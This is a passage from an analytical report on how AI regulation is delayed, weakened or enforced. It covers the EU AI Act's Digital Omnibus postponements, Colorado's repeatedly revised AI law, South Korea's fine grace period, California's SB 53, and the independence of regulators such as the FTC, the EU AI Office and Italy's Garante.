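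The accord could also make a stricter law harder to pass, as a weak existing rule does in Tsebelis's model. Trump can answer demands for a law by pointing to auditors, deadlines and a task force. That answer would no longer work if another serious accident made the accord look useless.

A trade between two issues seems more promising. Trump wants to override state laws and many Democrats want binding duties on frontier developers, so a bill that did both might leave each side better off. But Democrats already have three state laws on frontier models, including California's and New York's, and would give those up only for something at least as strong. The companies might also support such a bill, because once six of them are paying for auditors, they have a reason to want Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers to pay too.

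### Which parts lasted

| Measure | Did it bind AI developers? | Who could end it | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Yes | Any president | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | No | The government or the company | Survived the change of president and CAISI's renaming |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | No | Any president | In force, but so are the main state laws |
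| Review of new models, June 2026 | No | Any president, or a company that declines | In force, terms not public |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, one company | The executive branch | A newer Fable model is on sale |
| Accord, September 2026 | No | Each company for itself | First deadlines fall on 31 December |

The features that predict whether an executive order survives fit this case fairly well. The reporting duty had almost every weakness that research on executive orders identifies, the new president had campaigned against it, and his party controlled Congress. Commerce's regulation would have strengthened the duty but came too late.

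The testing agreements survived although they were legally weaker than the duty. They required little of the companies and gave them something useful, and a new administration could change the name and emphasis without ending the work. Voluntary arrangements may last because nobody gains much by ending them. That durability has limited value in a safety rule, since a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

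Policy for building AI was also more durable than policy for overseeing it. A week before leaving office, Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump left it out of his first-day revocations and replaced it with his own order in July 2025. That month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres. This continuity may reflect both presidents' support for the data centres rather than the difficulty of reversing construction, which had not begun.

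The accord and the June review have not yet been tested under a president who dislikes them. Because both parties now accept some form of pre-release testing, a Democratic successor would have more reason to strengthen than to revoke them. The greater danger in the next two years is that the companies do the minimum. They could hire auditors by 31 December, give them a narrow task and no deadline, and still keep every promise in the accord.

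## How AI laws are delayed and weakened after they pass

President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature, which no president can do to a statute. The EU, Colorado and South Korea have kept their AI laws but weakened them. The EU and Colorado postponed the central duties of their laws before those duties applied to anyone, and South Korea's science ministry promised not to fine companies for at least a year after its law took effect.

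*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows major American reforms after Congress passed them, focusing on laws that serve the general public at the expense of organised groups. Supporters of such a law tend to move on once it passes, while the groups that lost keep their lobbyists and their reasons to ask for changes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks, but later Congresses created new ones. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, has lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition, so returning to the old system would have hurt companies that had invested in the new one.

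Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it changes institutions and gets people to invest in it. If he is right, an AI law is weakest between its passage and the day its duties begin, when few companies have paid to comply, nobody has benefited and the regulator may not exist yet.

### Phased start dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but lawmakers gave its parts different start dates so that companies and regulators could prepare. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, changed some of those dates.

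| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with four extra months for one marking duty |
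| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12 months.

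These delays have a permanent effect because older systems are exempt. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that a company that lawfully sells a single copy before the start date can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. A tool for screening job applicants that launches in October 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but is now exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

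### Standards that arrive late

The act's duties for high-risk systems are broad. For example, providers must manage risks, use suitable training data and make a system accurate enough for its purpose. Technical standards are meant to turn these duties into tests that an engineer can run. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is legally presumed to comply.

In 2023 the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A company preparing for August 2026 would have had to guess how regulators would interpret the general wording. In many countries it could not have asked them, because governments were also late in appointing regulators.

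CEN and CENELEC have no formal say over the act's dates, but their late standards gave the Commission its main argument for postponement. The Commission was partly responsible too. The act lets it write "common specifications" when standards are missing, and it had to publish guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The amendment's preamble lists late specifications and guidance among the reasons for the delay, next to late standards. The work is hard, so this doesn't show bad faith, but a government that disliked a statutory duty could delay it in the same way, by being slow with the documents that companies need.

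### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

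The Commission published its proposal, and Parliament and the Council published their positions. Negotiators from the three institutions then settled the final wording in closed meetings, before members of Parliament voted in open session. Mondaq (2026) reported that a deal expected in late April slipped because the negotiators disagreed over the act's list of regulated products.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That would have let an executive body choose the start date within limits. In the final text, Parliament and the Council instead made those two dates the fixed start dates, so any further delay needs another vote.

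The amendment weakens the act in several ways besides the delays:

- Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. This duty had applied since February 2025, which makes it the clearest case of a duty already in force that the amendment softened.
- Most of the act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2028.
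- Fewer components count as "safety components", which makes fewer systems high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or performance, for example, does not qualify.
- The Commission may switch off particular requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

Other changes make the act stricter. The amendment adds the ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect such companies, fine them and charge them up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate.

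Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act regulates too much and wanted a larger change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Her complaint suggests that opponents of the high-risk rules got a later date but left most of the rules in place, and that they will seek further changes before December 2027.

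### What has applied since August 2026

The omnibus did not postpone any of the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to document them, and providers of the most capable ones have also had to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to change or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

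Transparency duties began on the same day. The Commission has published guidelines on them (Cobalt, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect.

The EU's rules for frontier models have kept their obligations and dates through one major amendment, but no fine under the new enforcement powers seems to have become public in their first four months. That is too short a time to call enforcement weak, since a fine requires an investigation first and the company has a right to reply.

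### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help make decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and users of these systems would have had to guard against discrimination, assess the systems' impact and make disclosures to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite his "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Almost immediately, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to revise it.

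The duties in Colorado's AI law were due to begin on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and asked legislators to address the AI law too. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. A deal between consumer advocates and the technology industry fell apart overnight, so Senator Rodriguez cut the bill down to a postponement until 30 June 2026. The House passed it by 48 votes to 14, and 12 of the 14 votes against came from Democrats who opposed the delay, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Neither side could pass the rewrite it wanted, but a majority preferred a delay to letting the law take effect on schedule.

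The state then agreed to delay all enforcement of the law. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to strike down the law, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser, which did not need the legislature's consent. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that xAI would delay its request for an injunction until the state had finished its rules, and that Weiser would not enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

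The replacement, Senate Bill 189, came out on 1 May. It built on a proposal that a working group of legislators, officials and other interested parties had released in March (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The bill then went through committees in both houses. At the first hearing, in a Senate committee on 5 May, 23 witnesses testified in less than an hour and a half, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Twelve supported the bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the state's technology trade group, ten wanted amendments and one was neutral. The final Senate vote came at 1:30 in the morning on 12 May, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Polis signed the bill two days later.

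The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The new law drops the requirements to prevent discrimination, conduct impact assessments and make disclosures to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

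### Grace periods and small budgets

Colorado's replacement law, which covers hiring, lending, insurance, housing and public benefits, also shows how a duty can stay in place while a penalty for ignoring it becomes less likely. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, if a correction is possible and the company did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. Nobody else can sue under the law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days of work a week (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026)).

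Weiser's department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied that such a statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions", and asked for a 12-month delay in the rules themselves (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Companies face their own version of the commitment problem, because Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, and his successor will be free to be stricter or more lenient.

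South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. It said that during this period it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and it places safety duties on developers of very large models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

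The ministry made this decision without a vote in the National Assembly. In 2025 a legislator had proposed postponing the law's regulatory duties for three years, but the Assembly did not adopt the proposal. The ministry then used its own discretion to give companies part of the same relief. It publicly announced the grace period in advance, but critics had no formal way to block it. The words "at least" also let the ministry decide when fines begin, and it could extend the grace period as easily as it started it.

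The EU has similarly left open whether the AI Office will have enough staff. Under the omnibus preamble, the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the preamble isn't binding, and the EU sets its budget separately.

### California weakened its bill before passing it

Unlike Colorado, California compromised before its law passed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying chiefly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken a two-thirds vote in each house.

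Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft for public comment and issued a final report in June 2025. SB 53, which he signed that September, drops the shutdown and audit requirements. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

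SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. It was much less exposed to delay than the EU's high-risk rules because developers write their own frameworks, so nobody had to wait for a standards body, and a handful of rich companies were already publishing similar documents. In exchange, the state required less of developers. A developer with a modest framework can comply with SB 53 more easily than it could have with SB 1047.

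### Are statutes brittle too?

| Change | Who had to agree | How public it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's veto, 2024 | Governor | Published reasons |
| Colorado's postponement, 2025 | Both houses and the governor | Recorded votes after six days of lobbying |
| South Korea's grace period, 2026 | Ministry | Announcement, no vote |
| Colorado's pause in enforcement, April 2026 | Attorney general, xAI and a judge | Court order, no vote |
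| Colorado's replacement law, May 2026 | Both houses and the governor | Committee stages in both houses and recorded votes, all in under two weeks |
| EU's postponement, 2026 | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Recorded votes in Parliament, closed final talks |

Colorado gives the best evidence that statutes are fragile. Its 2024 act was law for two years without ever binding a company, whereas Biden's executive order, a weaker legal instrument, made developers report to the government for about a year. The EU's delay hurt companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline, because they spent money earlier than rivals who bet on a postponement. A single delay may not change whether a company eventually complies, since it postpones the cost of complying along with the penalties. But if companies learn to treat statutory deadlines as negotiable, fewer of them will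 be ready for the next one.

The European record also supports the opposite view, that legislation is hard to delay. The Commission needed eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the Council to postpone some dates, whereas a president can postpone an executive order alone. Parliament and the Council also fixed the new dates in law and added a ban. If they had failed to agree, the high-risk duties would have started on time.

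An open vote protects a rule only if enough of the people voting want to keep it. Within weeks of the Colorado law's passage, the governor, the sponsor and the enforcer had all promised changes, and nobody with a veto was committed to the original text. Some Democrats put their objections to the weakening on record but could not stop it. Tsebelis's model predicts this outcome when all the veto players want to move a policy in the same direction.

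Every statute here also left some decisions to officials, and those decisions were no harder to change than an executive order. South Korea's ministry decided when fines would begin, Colorado's attorney general decided whether to enforce, and the Commission decided how soon to publish its guidance. A legislature that wants its AI law to last could leave fewer decisions to officials, for example by writing the date of the first fines and the regulator's budget into the law, though this would make the law less flexible.

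A statute seems to protect duties that already apply much better than duties that haven't started yet. The EU left its general-purpose rules, which had been in force for a year, unchanged but postponed its high-risk rules. Patashnik's argument would explain this, since model developers had already built compliance teams and many had signed the EU's code of practice. But the high-risk rules also depended on standards that weren't ready, and the transparency duties of August 2026 started on time although they had never applied before. One law isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The December 2027 start date for the high-risk rules may show which is right, because if the standards are ready by then and the EU still postpones the duties, missing standards won't explain the delay.

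## Whether independent regulators enforce AI rules more evenly

South Korea's science ministry, Colorado's attorney general and the European Commission each decided how soon or how strictly to apply an AI law that a legislature had passed. A government can instead give such decisions to a regulator it cannot instruct, hoping the regulator will treat the government's friends and critics alike. A regulator can have this independence in law (de jure) without having it in practice (de facto).

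### Why a government would give up control

The standard explanation comes from Majone's *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), which argues that democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions", bodies that do not answer to the current majority. Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) explains that politicians adapt their policies to new circumstances and to the next election, and that the original policy fails because people expect these changes and act accordingly.

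Suppose a government promises to fine any company that releases an AI model without safety tests. The country's leading developer skips the tests and launches a popular product, and nothing has gone wrong yet. A fine would annoy users and investors a few months before an election, so the minister doesn't impose one. The developer skipped the tests because it could foresee this. An official with a fixed term and no election to win has less to lose by imposing the fine, so delegating enforcement to such an official is another way to make the government's commitment credible.

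Majone thinks governments need credibility most where they cannot force people to comply, because a policy depends on foreign companies or on changing how people behave. Frontier AI meets both conditions in most countries, since the main developers are foreign and regulators rely on the judgement of those developers' engineers.

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, considers a second motive. A government that expects to lose power may give an agency control of a policy so that the next coalition cannot easily change it. A ruler who expects to stay for decades has little use for such protection, so autocracies should have fewer and weaker independent regulators.

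Neither motive is fairness, but fairer enforcement could be a side effect. The table uses the earlier example of a company that can pay 10 to comply with a rule or risk a fine of 4 each year, and assumes the rule has a 10 percent chance of repeal each year. It compares a regulator that favours the government's friends with one that treats everyone alike, assuming equal numbers of friends and critics.

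| Regulator | Yearly chance of a fine, friends | Yearly chance of a fine, critics | Who complies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict but selective | 10% | 80% | Critics only |
| Strict and even | 45% | 45% | Everyone |
| Weak and selective | 0% | 40% | Critics only |
| Weak and even | 20% | 20% | Nobody |

If every company broke the rule, the two strict regulators would catch the same number, but the one that enforces evenly gets twice as many companies to comply. Of the weak regulators, the uneven one gets more companies to comply, because a small effort spread evenly is too weak to deter any of them. Independence can therefore make enforcement fairer without making it more effective, and an understaffed regulator may need to concentrate on a few companies. It can do that fairly if it chooses them by the risk they pose.

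### Measuring independence in law and in practice

Gilardi built an index of legal independence by adapting one that economists had designed for central banks. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines five components:

- the status of the agency's head, such as the length of the term and the grounds for dismissal
- the status of the other members of its board
- its relationship with the government and parliament, including whether they can overturn its decisions
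- its control over its own money and organisation
- the regulatory powers it holds

Gilardi rated the independence of 33 regulators in seven West European countries and five sectors. Italy's electricity regulator scored 0.75 and Britain's telecommunications regulator 0.74, while Germany, where the government regulated electricity itself, scored 0 in that sector. Regulators of newly opened markets such as these tended to be more independent, which fits the theory that governments were trying to reassure investors. The number of veto players also affected how much governments delegated.

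Food safety is a closer comparison for AI safety, because its rules mainly protect the public. The four separate food safety agencies in the sample scored between 0.37 and 0.48. Governments seem to have been more willing to give up control for the sake of investors than for consumers, and the same may happen with AI.

A high independence score reflects an agency's statute and does not measure informal pressure from ministers. *The independence of regulatory authorities* similarly describes statutory provisions as shaping an agency's autonomy without fully determining it. In Commonwealth countries, for example, laws often give ministers broad powers that they seldom use, so an agency may be freer than its statute suggests. Elsewhere, politicians may ignore inconvenient provisions.

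Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether legal independence predicts independence in practice. They studied agencies in seven sectors and 17 West European countries. Nobody can observe every private threat or favour, so they used two proxies, both borrowed from research on central banks:

- Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that a change of agency head follows within six months. If a country had five changes of government and the agency head left soon after two of them, the score is 40 percent.
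- Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years a head stays in office. An average of five years gives 0.2.

Hanretty and Koop found that legal independence was an important predictor of regulators' independence in practice, but that the rule of law and the number of veto players mattered too. A government that needs a coalition partner's agreement to sack a regulator will do it less often. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, they also criticised the older indices and made new estimates of formal independence from data on 175 agencies worldwide.

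The proxies for independence can mislead, because an agency head who always obeys the minister may keep the job for ten years and so look very independent. The proxies also don't reveal selective enforcement, since an independent regulator may still favour large companies for its own reasons.

Congress designed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to be independent, but this evidently did not keep out political influence. Maria Correia (2014), in *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, found that companies with lasting political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Donations had more effect when they went to politicians who were better placed to put pressure on the SEC. Connected companies may differ in other ways, such as hiring better lawyers, but it is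 hard to explain by such differences why the choice of politician mattered.

### Formally independent agencies in autocracies

Hanretty and Koop studied only established democracies. For autocracies, the best evidence concerns central banks, whose results are easy to measure because a bank that obeys the government tends to print too much money. According to research that Gilardi summarises, legal independence should help only if it is difficult to withdraw, and withdrawing it is easier where few people or institutions can block a ruler's decisions.

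*Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (Bodea and Hicks, 2015) examined 78 countries between 1973 and 2008. It found that legal independence restrained money supply growth in democracies, where an opposition and a free press can expose interference, but did not find the same restraint in dictatorships. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) examined 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that independent central banks were associated with lower inflation even in non-democracies, though the effect was stronger in more democratic countries.

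A ruler can get around a law that protects an agency's independence. In Turkey, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, although the bank was legally free to set interest rates. Inflation later rose above 80 percent.

Evidence on other regulators in autocracies is thinner, and much of it comes from single countries. A regulator can be separate from a ministry and still lack important powers. China created a separate electricity regulator in 2003 but left price-setting with the state planning agency, and in 2013 it merged the regulator into the National Energy Administration.

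These findings suggest that legal independence may still help a little in an autocracy, but no autocracy in this comparison has given it to an AI regulator. The supervisors in Vietnam and Kazakhstan answer to the government or the president, and the CAC does not claim to be independent of the Communist Party.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law, including a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that covers AI products. Congress designed it to limit presidents' control over it. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and a president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

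On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that tightened White House control over independent agencies by requiring them to submit major draft regulations for White House review and follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* argues that the order might improve regulation, because independent agencies have often neglected economic analysis. But it credits agencies that are truly independent with making regulation more predictable and "even handed".

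In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not cite any of the statutory grounds for removal. Slaughter sued. The National Law Review reports that by June 2026 the commission had two members, both from the president's party.

The US Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf, so that voters can hold the president responsible. The court considered the FTC's power executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that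 had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal.

The court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is different. On the same day, it ruled that the administration had dismissed a member of the Federal Reserve's board without first letting her argue her case (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Other agencies are in a weaker position. Courts had applied the 1935 decision broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists many boards whose protections against removal are now in doubt.

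Under the ruling, if the new Congress creates a regulator that writes binding rules for frontier models and sues developers, the president will probably be able to dismiss its members at will. Congress can still put duties and deadlines into the law itself, and state attorneys general do not answer to the president. The FTC's role in policing the September 2026 accord is also less secure, because a commissioner who wanted to sue a company for falsely claiming to comply could be dismissed for it.

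#### The Rytr order

The FTC's treatment of Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service, shows what may change when a regulator loses its independence. In September 2024 the commission accused Rytr of helping customers produce fake reviews, one of five cases in its campaign against deceptive uses of AI (Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*). Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the Democratic majority approved an order banning it from offering any AI service for generating reviews. Both Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

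President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, which was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the only other commissioner was Mark Meador, also a Republican.

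The FTC had a respectable legal case for cancelling the order. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* points out that the original complaint identified no fake review that a customer had published and did not show that Rytr knew of any. It also quotes Ferguson's 2024 argument that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. Ferguson held this view well before the Action Plan, so the president did not have to impose it on him.

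The dismissals were probably unnecessary for this result as well. A new president normally gains a majority on the commission by filling vacancies, and three Republicans could have outvoted two Democrats. However, the Democrats could have published a dissent, as Ferguson and Holyoak did in 2024. The 2025 order cites both 2024 dissents and quotes Ferguson's, but no Democratic commissioner was left to dissent from it.

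The way the FTC chose the case is more troubling than its decision. The Action Plan required it to look for orders that burden the AI industry, so a company in another industry with an equally weak order against it got no such review. This favours the AI sector rather than a particular company, and the FTC still acts against AI companies. It cited its order against DoNotPay, which had sold an AI legal service, as an example of proper enforcement, and in September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about how companion chatbots affect children.

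The evidence of favouritism is stronger outside AI. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. The court could intervene because the FTC had singled out a critic. Courts rarely get to review a decision to leave an ally alone, because there is no penalty to appeal.

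*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to describe a risk that arises when agencies turn legal limits into standard tests that AI systems can apply. A later government can learn which actions pass the tests and steer enforcement against its opponents while staying within them. Human officials slow this down, since some will refuse or leak information. No real-world case supports the model yet, but it is a reason not to treat a consistent procedure as proof of even enforcement.

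In the Rytr case, the earlier FTC enforced more than its successor but not more evenly, since both the order and its cancellation followed party lines. Independence gave the losing side a vote and a published argument, which are useful to a later court or Congress, but it did not make the outcome less political.

### The EU's AI Office and the national authorities

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has less legal independence than the FTC had before 2025. It is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, and its staff work under the commissioners. The EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so France cannot lawfully order the office to spare Mistral. But the Commission also promotes European AI companies, proposes changes to the AI Act and negotiates trade deals. The same institution that would fine an American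 developer also negotiates tariffs with the United States.

A panel of independent scientists and the EU's courts limit the Commission's discretion. The panel can alert the AI Office to models that may pose systemic risks, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. Recent decisions on other digital rules suggest that the courts take this role seriously. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report in *European Legal Update* that the General Court annulled a decision designating Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a €4.1 billion competition fine on Google, according to *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026). It is much harder to use the courts to challenge the Commission's failure to open a case than to challenge a fine.

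National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules. The act requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and governments to give them enough money, staff and expertise. Its independence requirement is weaker than that of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which demands "complete independence" and forbids authorities to take instructions from anyone. The act applies the stricter standard only to some sensitive uses, such as AI for policing, border control and the courts.

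An Italian law of September 2025 gave the main AI Act tasks to the national cybersecurity agency and the Agency for Digital Italy. Both work under the government and are less independent than the Italian data protection authority, which had wanted the role.

#### Pressure from Washington

The American government has openly tried to influence how the EU enforces its digital rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital laws he thought discriminated against American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules.

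The pressure seems to have affected the timing of enforcement. According to press reports, the Commission held back a fine on Google's advertising business in early September 2025 after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. In December it fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

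The Commission fined American companies during a trade dispute, which is evidence against the claim that Washington can veto European enforcement. American pressure may still have affected the size of the fines or which companies the Commission investigated. If a separate agency had enforced the rules, no trade commissioner would have taken part in its decisions, but national governments would still have faced the tariffs and could have cut its budget.

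The Commission has not yet publicly fined an AI model provider. If Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek all fail to supply the same document, its response to each will be a useful test of whether it enforces the rules evenly.

### Italy's data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against more AI chatbots than most regulators have. Parliament elects the Garante's board members, and the GDPR protects them from government instructions.

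| Service | First order | Fine | Outcome in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika (American companion chatbot) | Block, February 2023 | €5 million, announced May 2025 | Company's challenge pending when the fine was announced |
| ChatGPT (American) | Temporary ban, March 2023 | €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled March 2026 |
| DeepSeek (Chinese) | Ban, January 2025 | None announced | No ruling reported, ban still in force in March 2026 |

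The Garante found that Luka, the company behind Replika, had no legal basis for using people's data, gave them inadequate information and did not check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude children (Garante's *AI*). It made the same three findings against OpenAI and also found that OpenAI had not reported a March 2023 data leak or run a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered.

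OpenAI kept its service in Italy by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and introducing age checks, all within weeks of the ban, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These changes to a widely used product came long before any fine.

The fine itself failed. On 21 March 2025 a court in Rome suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. A year later the court annulled it without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026) concerns only which country's authority could act:

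1. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main European office leads cases that affect several countries.
2. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT was launched, so every national authority could act against it. The Garante opened its formal case in January 2024.
3. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment.
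4. In the court's view, any unfinished case then had to move to Ireland, so the Garante had no power to impose a fine that November.

The Garante had sent Ireland the parts of the case about continuing violations and kept the parts about violations that had already ended. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, which said that such transfers "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court said this wording did not exclude violations that had ended.

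*Establish, Then Escape?* disputes this. It argues that Ireland probably cannot punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office, which would leave no regulator able to punish it. It also warns that DeepSeek could avoid punishment the same way. A dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, and if it opened an office in one EU country shortly before a fine, every pending case might fail. As of March 2026, the Garante had not said whether it would appeal.

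Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek within days of its chatbot becoming popular. The companies behind the chatbot denied that EU law applied to them. The Garante replied that it did, because Italians could use the service through its website (Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), took effect immediately and left the company free to go to court.

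On this record, the Garante's AI enforcement looks fairly even, though three cases cannot prove it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, remains banned, while the American company OpenAI returned after about a month. This could look like favouritism, but OpenAI cooperated and changed its product, whereas DeepSeek denied that the authority had any power over it. The Garante also acted against two American chatbots before it banned a Chinese one. According to Garante (2026), the authority's 2025 warning to people who use AI to imitate others' voices or faces named Grok and ChatGPT alongside Clothoff, an obscure service for making fake nudes.

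The GDPR gives every national authority in the EU the same legal protection, so independence alone does not explain why Italy did so much. Several authorities opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but only Italy's has published a final decision on its launch. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Luxembourg's administrative court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in the same month as the Rome ruling, largely because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

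Ireland's regulator got quick results without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to stop plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with stronger safeguards. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. But neither agreement produced a ruling that would bind other companies.

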